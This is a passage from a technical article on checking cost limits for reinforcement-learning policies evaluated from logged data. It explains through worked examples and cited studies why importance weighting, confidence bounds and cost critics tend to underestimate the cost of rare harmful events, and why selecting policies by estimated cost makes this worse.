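Suppose the log holds 5,000 episodes. A costly event has a probability of 0.0001 per logged episode. The log contains half a costly event on average, and the chance that it contains none is

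$$(1-0.0001)^{5000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

If hazards make up exactly 1% of the log, the cost model contributes 0.01 to the estimate. Each costly fast hazard adds 50 × 9 / 5,000 = 0.09, and each fast hazard that costs nothing subtracts 50 × 1 / 5,000 = 0.01. Without a costly event, the estimate is therefore 0.01 or less.

| Costly events in the log | Share of logs | Average estimate | Verdict at a limit of 0.03 |
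|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.005 | False pass |
| 1 | 30% | 0.095 | Fails, correctly |
| 2 | 8% | 0.185 | Fails, correctly |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0.28 | Fails, correctly |

The average over all four rows is 0.05, but hardly any single log gives an estimate near that value. Most estimates are much too low, and a minority are two or more times too high. The plain weighted average has the same skew. It is zero in 61% of logs and 0.1 in 30%.

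Larger logs help only slowly.

| Episodes in the log | Expected costly events | Share of logs with a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 7% |

Doubling the log from 10,000 to 20,000 episodes barely changes the result. A single costly event adds 0.045 to the estimate at 10,000 episodes, which is usually enough to fail the candidate. At 20,000 it adds only 0.0225, which brings the estimate to 0.0325, and one or two harmless fast hazards can lower it back to the limit.

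The weight of 50 makes the average right, but it adds no evidence. A log of 5,000 episodes contains one fast hazard on average, the same number as 100 episodes driven by the candidate. Those 100 episodes would also show no cost about 61% of the time.

### Unbiased estimates that usually favour the wrong policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, study the same skew in a choice between two policies. They call a selection method fair if it picks the better policy at least as often as the worse one. Importance weighting can be unfair in this sense even though its estimates are unbiased.

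In the simplest case, the logging policy takes the better of two actions with probability $p$, and the candidate always takes it. If the better action never occurs in a log of $n$ records, the candidate's estimated reward is zero and the logging policy scores higher. This happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at least one half when $p$ is below roughly $\ln(2)/n$. For 5,000 records, that threshold is about 0.00014. The costly event in the hazard example has a probability of 0.0001, which is below the threshold.

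Their outcomes are rewards, so a good policy looks bad when a rare outcome is missing from the log. If the outcomes are costs, the same gap makes the estimated cost of a dangerous policy too low.

As $p$ falls in their example, the candidate's advantage grows, yet the weighted estimates pick it less often. Similarly, a more careful logging policy would make the vehicle's safety check weaker. If that policy went fast in only 0.2% of hazards instead of 2%, the correct weight would be 500 and the candidate's true cost would still be 0.05. But 95% of logs with 5,000 episodes would contain no costly event, so the violation would almost always go unnoticed.

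Doroudi and colleagues add that estimates combining a model with weights must also be unfair, because models and weights are each unfair on their own. The table above for the doubly robust estimate shows an example.

### Why longer episodes make the skew worse

When the weight is a product of per-step ratios, small differences between policies are enough to produce the skew. Suppose the logging policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio at each step is then 1.2 or 0.8.

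The average weight is 1 for episodes of any length. But a typical logged episode of 100 steps contains each action 50 times, so its weight is $(1.2 \times 0.8)^{50} \approx 0.13$. After 500 steps the typical weight is about 0.00004. The average stays at 1 because a few episodes have enormous weights. The average squared weight is $1.04^T$ after $T$ steps, which is about 50 for 100 steps and more than 300 million for 500. A log of ordinary size usually lacks those episodes, so most estimates of an end-of-episode cost are too low.

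Doroudi and colleagues give an extreme case with two actions and 50 steps, where only one sequence of actions earns any reward. They calculate that a fair choice would need more than $10^{14}$ logged episodes.

They also simulated a task in which half the episodes had 2 steps and half had 80. The logging policy chose at random between two actions. One candidate policy nearly always took the action that earned a reward of 1 per step in the long episodes, so its true value was about 39.6. The median weighted estimate over 100 simulations was 0.010, the contribution of the short episodes alone. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to reduce noise, gave a median of 0.020. If the rewards were costs, a policy with an expected cost of almost 40 would pass a limit of 0.03 in at least half of the simulations.

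Similar overlap does not guarantee a fair comparison either. In another of their tasks, one policy collected small rewards immediately, while the other moved through a chain of ten situations to reach much larger ones. The weights had the same distribution for both policies. With 1,000 logged episodes, the plain weighted estimate still ranked the policy with the small rewards higher about 60% of the time, and dividing by the sum of the weights raised that to about 95%. Applied to costs, the same error would give a candidate whose actions lead to serious harm ten steps later a lower estimated cost than one that causes minor harm at once.

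Without assumptions about the environment, even the best achievable error guarantees grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, as Mehrabi and Wager (2024) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*. This growth disappears if the next situation depends only on the current situation and action, because an analyst can then use density ratios instead of products of per-step weights.

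Density ratios can still become very large. Mehrabi and Wager mention a queue in which the candidate raises the arrival rate. In a standard single-server queue, the probability of finding $s$ customers is $(1-\rho)\rho^s$, where $\rho$ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If the candidate raises $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the density ratio is $0.8 \times 1.2^s$, which is about 31 for 20 customers and about 1,200 for 40. If harm comes from long waits, it is concentrated in long queues, which are rarest in the log and have the largest weights.

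If the candidate raised $\rho$ above about 0.71, the average squared weight would be infinite, and the usual formulas for statistical error would no longer apply. Mehrabi and Wager find that the standard doubly robust estimate is brittle when ratios are unbounded, so they truncate the ratios. When checking a cost limit, truncation brings back the bias described in the previous section.

### Bounds that measure the noise from the log

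A cautious organisation could compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate itself. The usual bound treats the average as normally distributed:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual episodes' contributions to the estimate. If the normal approximation holds, the bound is above the true cost in 95% of logs.

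In a log of 5,000 episodes with 50 hazards, none of them fast, each hazard contributes 1 and every other episode contributes 0, so $s$ is about 0.1 and the bound is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.1 / √5,000, or about 0.012. If one of the 50 hazards is fast but harmless, the estimate drops to 0 but $s$ rises to 0.7, and the bound is about 0.016. More harmless fast hazards bring the bound down again. Every log without a costly event therefore passes the candidate, so the false pass rate is still about 61%, although the bound is supposed to be wrong in only 5% of logs.

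The event missing from the estimate is also missing from $s$. Using the true standard deviation of about 4.5 instead would put the bound at about 0.12 for the log with no fast hazards.

Bootstrapping fails in the same way. It draws new data sets of the same size from the log, with replacement, recomputes the estimate for each, and takes a high percentile of the results as the bound. If the log has no costly event, neither does any data set drawn from it.

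The false pass rate of the normal bound falls to 5% at about 30,000 episodes, because 95% of logs that large contain at least one costly event. But an analyst can't tell that 30,000 is enough without knowing how rare the event is. If going fast in a hazard cost 100 in one case out of 20, instead of 10 in one case out of two, the expected cost would be the same, but the analyst would need about 300,000 episodes.

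### Bounds that allow for unseen events

A bound that holds for any distribution must allow for high-cost records that happen to be missing from the log. It does this through the range $b$, the difference between the highest and lowest values that one record could contribute. In the hazard example, the highest weighted cost is 50 × 10 = 500 and the lowest is 0, so $b = 500$.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average and the range. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

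$$J \;\le\; \hat J_{\text{weighted}} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 5,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the added term is 500 × √(2.996 / 10,000) = 8.65.

The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil also uses the variance in the log, so the range matters less:

$$J \;\le\; \hat J_{\text{weighted}} + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the weighted costs. If the log has no costly event, $s$ and the estimate are both zero. The last term is still 7 × 500 × 3.689 / (3 × 4,999) = 0.86.

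Both bounds are valid, and the candidate fails under both, but a perfectly safe candidate would fail too. Even if every fast hazard had the maximum cost of 10, the expected cost would be only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so a bound of 0.86 provides no information about this vehicle.

If the log contained no costly events, certifying a limit of 0.03 would take about 416 million episodes with Hoeffding's bound and about 143,000 with the Maurer–Pontil bound. The minimum for any valid bound that assumes only a known range is about 50,000.

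That minimum follows from a short calculation. An event with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ records with probability of about $e^{-pn}$, which is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. An expected cost of 0.03 is hardest to detect when it comes entirely from records worth 500, with a probability of 0.03 / 500 = 0.00006. Such a cost would leave no trace in more than 5% of logs unless

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{3}{0.00006} = \frac{3 \times 500}{0.03} = 50{,}000.$$

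If a bound passed candidates whenever a smaller log contained no costly event, it would therefore too often pass a candidate that is just over the limit.

The candidate exceeds the limit if going fast in a hazard incurs a cost more than 30% of the time. Ruling that out with 95% confidence requires about nine such events in a row without a cost, since $0.7^9 \approx 0.04$. The logging policy takes 45,000 episodes on average to produce nine of these events, while the candidate would take 900.

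Even with 50,000 episodes, the check would often reject safe candidates. Suppose the true expected cost is 0.01, a third of the limit, because fast hazards are costly only 10% of the time. The log then contains one costly event on average. If one such event prevents certification, the candidate passes in only 37% of logs.

Doroudi and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their algorithms for choosing between policies return no answer when the largest possible weights are too high for a reliable comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the inequalities behind these algorithms are loose enough to limit their practical use.

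### Which side a high-confidence bound protects

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid the enormous range when computing a lower bound on reward. They scale each episode's reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the episode's weight, and replace any result above a threshold with the threshold itself. This can only reduce the expected value, so a lower bound on the reduced value is also a lower bound on the true one. The threshold replaces the range in the Maurer–Pontil formula. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

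They tested this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. The log had 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The largest weighted reward in the log was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. The average was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound on expected reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
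| Maurer–Pontil | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Anderson's lower bound does well because it depends on the largest value in the log rather than the largest possible value. An upper bound of the same kind needs the largest possible value, because unseen records could have values that high.

The threshold is one-sided, like the caps in the previous section. Capping weighted costs at 100 in the hazard example would reduce their average to 0.01, so with enough data the candidate would pass even a test based on an upper confidence bound.

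The method is valid for costs if the analyst first converts each cost into a non-negative reward, such as 10 minus the cost. Capping then lowers the expected reward, which raises the implied cost. Suppose the threshold is 10. Episodes without a hazard count as 10. Slow hazards count as 0 because the candidate never goes slowly there, and the few fast hazards hardly affect the average. The capped average is about 9.9, so the implied cost is about 0.1, as if every fast hazard incurred a cost. With the Maurer–Pontil allowance for noise, the upper bound at 5,000 episodes is about 0.16. This is much tighter than 0.86, and the candidate correctly fails.

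But a threshold of 10 would also fail a harmless candidate, no matter how much data the log held, because the implied cost can't fall much below 0.1. Raising the threshold to 500 would remove that lower limit but bring back the wide range. By the same formula, a candidate whose fast driving never caused harm would then need more than 600,000 logged episodes to pass. Turning the costs round therefore prevents false passes, mostly by rejecting any candidate whose actions rarely appear in the log.

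A recent experiment with the original lower bound shows the same conservatism. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* uses the bound to check whether a new film recommender earns at least 95% of the old one's reward. The simulation was based on real film ratings and had 800 films that the old policy could recommend and 200 new ones that it could not. With 500,000 logged recommendations, the method almost always met the safety requirement but hardly ever recommended a new film. A film that never appears in the log adds nothing to the weighted reward, so its reward counts as zero in the bound. If the same weighting were applied to costs, the film's cost would also count as zero, and the film would look harmless.

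### Model-based intervals inherit the model's bias

A model can fill gaps in a log, so it produces much narrower intervals than weights do. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) resample episodes from the log with replacement, fit a model of the environment to them, simulate the candidate in the model and record its average reward. They repeat this many times and take a low percentile of the averages as a lower bound. For a cost limit, one would instead take a high percentile as an upper bound. On two test tasks, this and a related method needed far less data than methods based on weights alone.

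The repetitions measure how much the model varies between samples, but they do not detect errors that every version of the model shares. Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of such bias. If the log has no data on an action, the model's predictions for it rest on an assumption. If no model of the chosen form can represent the real environment, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the data grows.

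The earlier coarse cost model, which does not distinguish fast from slow driving, is an example of the second kind. Suppose a log of 5,000 episodes contains 50 hazards and one costly event. The model predicts a cost of 10 / 50 = 0.2 for every hazard, so it estimates the candidate's expected cost at 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Some of the resampled logs contain the costly event three times, so the 95th percentile is about 0.006. The candidate passes comfortably even though the log contains the event that should have made it fail. With more data, the interval narrows around 0.001, a fiftieth of the true cost.

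The first source of bias is easier to control. Hanna and colleagues suggest assumptions that lower the estimated reward wherever data is missing. For a cost limit, the equivalent is to assume a high cost for any action missing from the log.

They also derive a limit on the bias. For episodes of $L$ steps with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ at each step,

$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; 2L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{H\sim\mu}\left[w(H)\,\ln\frac{p_\pi(H)}{\hat p_\pi(H)}\right]}.$$

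Here $V$ is the candidate's true expected reward, $\hat V$ is the model's estimate, and $w(H)$ is the weight of a logged episode $H$. The fraction compares how likely the candidate is to produce that episode in the real environment and in the model. The bias can therefore be large when the model gives too little probability to episodes the candidate would often produce, even if it predicts the logged policy's episodes well.

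Hanna and colleagues found this limit too loose to add to the interval because it scales with the maximum reward. They use it only to identify settings where model-based estimates are risky. Measuring it would also require importance weights, so for the vehicle it would again depend on a few fast hazards.

Hanna and colleagues' second method bootstraps a doubly robust estimate with normalised weights. With exact weights, a large enough log removes the model's bias, but an estimate from a small log still cannot account for an event that never occurred in it. They call bootstrap intervals "semi-safe" because the intervals have no finite-sample guarantee. The method assumes that the log is representative, and a log with no costly events is not representative of a candidate that causes a costly event in one of every 200 episodes.

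### What a certificate covers

Some methods give valid guarantees with little data by certifying something other than the policy's expected cost. *Certified Safety Curation* selects logged episodes that appear safe and trains a policy to imitate them. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen episodes from the log as over or under a cost budget. A statistical test on these labels checks whether at most 25% of the selected episodes are over budget. The chance of certifying a selection that breaks this limit is at most 10%.

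The test needs few labels because each one records only whether an episode went over budget. The strictest selection keeps 15% of the log, so it includes about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. The selection passes if no more than about four of those 30 are over budget.

This certificate covers the training data but not the policy. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, within the 25% target, but the resulting policies had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Policies that imitated only within-budget episodes still exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks. The certificate was issued on only 4 of the 15 main tasks, although the trained policies met the budget on 12.

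The 10% limit also applies to how often the whole procedure issues a false certificate, not to the share of issued certificates that are false. In repeated draws of the 200 labels for a navigation task called PointGoal2, the method issued a certificate about 5% of the time, and all 283 were wrong. On PointGoal1, where safe selections were available, it issued one 65% of the time and only 7% were wrong. Similarly, a candidate over the cost limit is unlikely to pass a check based on a 95% upper bound on cost, but if it does pass, the result is false.

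*Certified Safety Curation* also tried to certify the average cost of the selected episodes instead of the share that exceeded the budget. This succeeded on only one task, in 5–8% of draws. Even a successful certificate would barely constrain the policy's expected cost, because imperfect imitation can add up to $2T^2 c_{\max}\,\epsilon$ to it. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\epsilon$ is the average difference between the policy's action probabilities and those in the selection. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a difference of 0.00001 could add 20, which is the entire budget on some tasks.

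The study then certified the policies by running them in the simulator, which requires no importance weights. Bounding how often episodes go over budget was still different from bounding their average cost. If none of 100 episodes goes over budget, the chance of exceeding the budget is at most 2.3%, with 90% confidence. But an episode can cost up to 1,000, so a 2.3% chance of the worst outcome would add 23 to the expected cost, and the budgets were 20 or 25. A bound on the average therefore has to use the size of each cost and allow for large costs that the test runs missed.

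The Maurer–Pontil range term shows how much data this takes. For a range of 1,000 and 90% confidence, the term is about 71 with 100 episodes. That exceeds the budget of 25, so no policy could pass, however low its observed costs. With 2,000 episodes, the term falls to 3.5. Using 2,000 new episodes per policy, the study certified the expected cost of all five policies trained for a task on 10 of the 15 tasks. CarButton2 was not certified because its highest bound was 26.1, although its average cost was 18.4.

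These figures assume that the episodes were collected by running the policy itself. If they came from another policy's log and the weights could reach 50, the range would be 50,000, and the amount added to the bound with 2,000 episodes would be 175 instead of 3.5.

The study covered 75 trained policies, five for each task. In eight of the 15 failing cases, the median episode was over budget, so the policy was unsafe in at least half of its episodes. A few dozen test runs would expose such a policy without any special treatment of rare events.

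However, eight out of 15 is a narrow majority, and these benchmark tasks produce costs far more often than the vehicle does. Even policies trained only on episodes within budget exceeded the budget in up to about a quarter of their runs. The remaining failures are closer to the hazard example, since most of their episodes were within budget. One PointCircle1 policy had a median cost of 14 against a budget of 25, but its average cost was still over budget. The vehicle is a more extreme case, as 199 out of 200 episodes under the candidate policy had zero cost.

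## What happens when the policy was chosen because its estimated cost is low?

The false pass rates so far apply to a candidate that somebody chose before looking at the log, but most candidates come from a search. A training algorithm compares many policies, rejects those whose estimated cost is over the limit, and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. If the search and the safety check use the same estimates, the check is no longer a fair test, because the search has already selected for low cost estimates.

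### Searching among unsafe policies

Suppose 20 policies each have a true expected cost of 0.05, and the limit is 0.03. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. To pass, a policy needs an estimate at least two standard deviations below its true cost, which has a probability of about 0.023. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

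$$1-(1-0.0228)^{20} \approx 0.37.$$

A longer search makes a false pass almost certain.

| Policies searched | Chance that at least one passes | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.050 |
| 20 | 37% | 0.031 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.018 |

A search can return an unsafe policy even when nearly all the policies that pass are safe. Suppose the search also includes 20 slower policies with a true cost of 0.02, a lower reward and equally noisy estimates. On average, about 17 of these pass, along with 0.46 unsafe policies, so fewer than 3% of passing policies are over the limit. But the unsafe policies drive faster and earn more reward, so the search picks one whenever any pass, which still happens 37% of the time.

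Unsafe policies pass more often when their estimates are noisier. If the standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.01, each unsafe policy would pass 16% of the time, seven times as often. Estimates are noisiest for policies whose actions are rare in the log, so the search favours actions for which the log has little evidence.

Estimates from the same log usually have correlated errors, which makes the search less dangerous. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 policies passes falls to about 20%. This helps little in the hazard example, where a log without a costly event makes every fast policy look safe at once.

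An upper confidence bound designed for one policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all 20 policies are barely over the limit, and each has an exact, independent 95% bound. Each policy then has about a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An analyst can use stricter bounds that allow for 20 comparisons, but a training algorithm may go through thousands of policies without listing them.

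### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Most training algorithms adjust a single policy in small steps rather than choosing from a list of policies. They use a cost critic, a cost value function that they update as the policy changes. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost tends to favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as choosing the lowest of 20 estimates tends to favor one that is too low.

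The proof is short. In situation $x$, the lowest prediction cannot exceed the prediction for any particular action $b$:

$$\min_a \hat Q(x,a) \le \hat Q(x,b).$$

If every prediction is unbiased, averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_a \hat Q(x,a)] \le Q(x,b)$. This holds for every $b$, including the action with the lowest true cost, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q(x,a)\big] \le \min_a Q(x,a).$$

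For example, suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic independently predicts 4 or 6 for each with equal probability. Both predictions are 6 only a quarter of the time, so the lower prediction averages 4.5. The bias is largest when the actions have similar costs. If the second action had a true future cost of 20 instead, the first action would always have the lower prediction, which would average 5.

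Repeated updates spread this bias from one situation to another. Gao and colleagues describe the update that some algorithms use while the policy is over its limit:

$$\hat Q(x,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(x,a) + \alpha\big[c + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat Q(x',a') - \hat Q(x,a)\big].$$

Here $x'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs slightly less weight. The prediction moves towards a target that contains a minimum, so it picks up the bias of that minimum. The prediction for the previous situation then picks up the same bias.

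Suppose a drive involves ten choices between two actions and always ends in a collision with a cost of 5. Costs are not discounted, and each prediction has a new error of +1 or −1 on top of any error in its target. At the last choice, the lower of the two predictions is 0.5 too low on average. One choice earlier, both targets already include that shortfall, and taking the lower prediction adds another 0.5. By the first choice the shortfall is 5, so the predicted cost averages zero even though a collision is certain. Real critics average over many records, which reduces the new error at each step, but the shortfalls still accumulate.

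Other algorithms never take an exact minimum. They move the policy slightly in whichever direction lowers its predicted cost. Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about reward estimates to this case. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small step that lowers predicted cost, and $\pi'$ the policy after the matching step that lowers true cost. If $\hat Q(\pi)$ and $Q(\pi)$ are a policy's average predicted and true costs, then

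$$\hat Q(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat Q(\pi') \;\le\; Q(\pi') \;\le\; Q(\hat\pi).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does better on the measure it was adjusted for. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not overpredict the cost of $\pi'$. An unbiased critic satisfies this assumption, but a deliberately pessimistic one may not.

None of this applies to a policy chosen without the critic. Evaluating such a policy means averaging predictions over its actions, without taking a minimum, so unbiased predictions give an unbiased estimate.

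### Predicted and measured costs during training

Experiments confirm that critics often underestimate the cost of the policies trained on them. Most of the direct measurements come from online training, in which the policy keeps acting in a simulator and the critic keeps learning from the results, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluation from a fixed log.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, an algorithm that reuses records from earlier policies and penalises cost. On two simulated tasks, they compared the critic's cost predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 episodes under the current policy. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

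Gao and colleagues then examined two algorithms that learn from the current policy's own data, CPO and a PID Lagrangian method. Both consistently underestimated cost across several tasks when compared with average costs over 1,000 episodes. Data from old policies therefore cannot be the only cause of the underestimation.

Neither experiment shows how much of the gap comes from selection. Sparse data and the choice of loss function can also make a critic underestimate cost. A cleaner test would apply the same critic to the trained policy and to a policy that played no part in training the critic. If the critic underestimated cost only for the trained policy, selection would be the likely explanation.

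Recent results suggest that sparse data causes much of the problem. Li and Kooij compared predicted and recorded costs on five robot navigation tasks, with ten training runs per method. Costs were rare in these tasks, and the critics underestimated them early in training, when the policies also broke their limits. The policies had had little time to exploit the critics' errors by then, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the early gap. Li and Kooij concluded that with sparse costs, underestimation was a bigger obstacle than how the policy explored.

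Online training can correct such errors because it collects new data. If an online critic underestimates the cost of an action, the policy takes that action more often, the observed costs enter the data and the estimate rises. With a fixed log, the policy shifts towards the same action, but there is no new data to correct the estimate. This suggests that selection does more harm in offline training, although these experiments did not test that. However, online critics must evaluate a policy that keeps changing, which is harder than evaluating a fixed candidate.

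Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, relies on new data too. It stores situations in which the policy incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar situations. It adjusts this extra cost by comparing predicted costs with those from new episodes. In their tests, the critic's error approached zero, and the method never broke the limit on four tasks in which robots had to stay below a speed limit.

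Adding a fixed amount to every prediction worked less well. Violations were more frequent when adding 5 than when adding 3, perhaps because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change which actions have the lowest predicted cost. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from an existing log when unsafe records are too expensive to collect, but a log without violations would leave the memory empty.

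### Adding a margin for disagreement

Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no memory of past violations. They train several cost critics and replace the single prediction with

$$\hat Q_{\text{cautious}}(x,a) = \bar Q(x,a) + k\,s(x,a),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the critics' average prediction, $s$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. The idea is that critics agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little.

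In their online experiments, violations were much more common without the margin ($k = 0$), and training never reached a policy within the limit on two of the tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1. Larger values of $k$ generally reduced cost, but too large a value also limited the reward.

They also tested the method on an advertising platform, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. This is closer to offline use, since each policy relied on old data for a week. The data covered 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment. In the fourth week, the cautious method missed these targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. The improvement is useful but modest, and the test did not compare estimated with actual costs.

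Li and Kooij's critics predict a distribution of future costs. The critics can discard the lowest parts of that distribution, but this slowed learning on the navigation tasks, so there the researchers based the cautious estimate on the highest predicted costs instead. In a driving simulator, their method had 12 collisions in 2,000 test episodes at an intersection, compared with 23 for Wu and colleagues' method. The car also left the road in two other episodes under Li and Kooij's method. Each of these 14 events had a cost of 10, so the average cost per episode was 0.07, seven times the limit of 0.01. Exceeding the limit is not surprising, because the researchers had set it near zero to push the cost as low as possible. They trained each method only once on this task, and their method also explores differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of the critics.

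### Cautious critics on fixed logs

Caution matters more when policies are trained on fixed logs, because they can't collect the records that would reveal an underestimated cost. In COptiDICE, Lee and colleagues constrained an upper bound on the cost instead of the estimate itself. Guo and colleagues later compared COptiDICE with their own method, which uses the mean-plus-disagreement formula and keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour. The table gives their results for four simulated robots with speed limits. Costs are scaled so that anything above 1 is over the limit.

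| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the whole log | 4.36 | 19.04 | 12.14 | 5.38 |
| COptiDICE | 11.41 | 0.00 | 7.84 | 2.34 |
| CPQ, with a pessimistic cost critic | 0.00 | 14.7 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on three of the four tasks, and on Ant it had a higher cost than plain imitation. However, Guo and colleagues report that it stayed within limits of 10, 20 and 30 in a separate test. The main comparison used a limit of 10, so the two results conflict unless the separate test covered only HalfCheetah. The main comparison is therefore weak evidence against upper bounds on cost.

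CPQ's results show that pessimism can still allow too much cost, or can give up too much reward. CPQ was far over the cost limit on HalfCheetah. On Walker2D it stayed within the limit, but its reward was only 0.08, against 0.74 for Guo and colleagues' method. As in the online experiments, these are costs of trained policies, so they don't show whether the critics' bounds were above the true cost.

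Staying close to the logged behaviour also limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the critic. Guo and colleagues prove that the policy's cost can exceed the logging policy's cost by at most

$$\frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ limits how much the two policies differ, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ depends on how much their actions differ in future cost. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the highest cost per step is 1, and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is only 0.0001. The $c_{\max}$ part alone then comes to about 141. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the guarantee says nothing about whether a policy meets its limit.

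The artificial examples that Tao and colleagues generate raise predicted costs whether or not several critics disagree. For a single decision, their formula gives

$$\hat q(x,a) = q(x,a) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x,a)}{p_{\text{log}}(x,a)},$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ and $p_{\text{log}}$ are the shares of an action in the generated examples and in the log, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If fast hazards made up 1% of the generated examples and 0.02% of the log, the ratio would be 50, the same as the importance weight. With $\lambda = 0.16$ the prediction would rise by 4, which is just enough to offset the faulty model's shortfall. But the log gives no reason to choose 0.16. The formula would also add 4 if going fast were harmless, so the correction can protect against a missing event only by penalising safe actions that are equally rare.

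Another way to reduce the bias is to restrict which actions the minimum is taken over. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* notes that minimising over all possible actions leads to underestimated hazards, because some of those actions are missing from the log. The method therefore uses only logged actions and fits a low value within the range of their hazard estimates instead of the exact minimum. It also trains two hazard critics and takes the higher prediction.

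In the earlier example with predictions of 4 or 6, the higher of two critics' predictions for an action is 6 three quarters of the time if their errors are independent. The lowest of these higher predictions averages 5.125 across two actions, slightly above the true cost of 5. Across three actions it averages about 4.84, which is again an underestimate. If both critics make the same errors, taking the higher prediction has no effect, and the average for two actions is still 4.5.

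In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating a policy's cost separately because they consider such estimates unstable. They subtract a multiple of the cost from each recorded reward, train a policy on the result with an ordinary offline algorithm, and repeat this while choosing among a few possible multiples. They report good results on standard benchmarks, even with strict limits.

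This removes one source of error from training, but selection can still affect the choice of multiple. The convergence theory for the practical method assumes an unbiased estimate of the combined value of reward and cost for the policy that training returns. Choosing a policy because that estimate is high makes the assumption doubtful. The organisation still needs a cost estimate to compare with its limit before deployment.

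### When all the models miss the same event

A margin based on disagreement works only if the models' disagreement reflects their actual error. In the case with 20 unsafe policies, suppose an analyst adds twice the models' standard deviation to each estimate. If that standard deviation matches the true value of 0.01, the chance of any false pass falls from 37% to less than 0.1%. If the models disagree only half that much, the chance is 2.7%. If their errors are identical, they do not disagree, so the margin is zero and the chance remains 37%.

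The critics that Wu and colleagues train share the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights, so they can all make the same underestimate. Suppose a log of 5,000 episodes contains a single fast hazard, which cost 10. With the earlier four pseudo-records, a model predicts a cost of 2 for going fast in a hazard. In this simple case, every model reaches the same prediction whatever its starting weights, so the margin is zero. The estimated cost is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the policy falsely passes for any value of $k$.

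Training each model on a different resample of the log would make the models disagree somewhat. Some resamples would omit the costly record and others would repeat it, so the predictions would average about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. With $k = 2$, the cautious prediction is about 4.7, and the candidate correctly fails. With $k = 0.5$, which Wu and colleagues used in two of their tasks, the cautious prediction is about 2.5, and the candidate passes.

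As with bootstrap bounds, resampling cannot help if the log contains no costly event. Every model then predicts zero cost for a fast hazard, so the margin is also zero. Neural networks might still differ somewhat because of their random initialization, but those differences would not reflect how often a fast hazard causes harm.

Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this limit. On PointButton2, where costs are rare, the cautious prediction did not exceed the measured cost early in training, although it did on another task. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs. Li and Kooij warn that their critics may give estimates that are too similar for unfamiliar actions, because training pushes all of them in the same direction. They suggest methods that make the critics more diverse, which may reveal uncertainty that similar critics miss.

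Training a policy on the cautious prediction also reintroduces selection. The policy moves towards actions with a low average prediction and little disagreement between models, including actions whose cost every model underestimates.

### Testing on data that the search did not use

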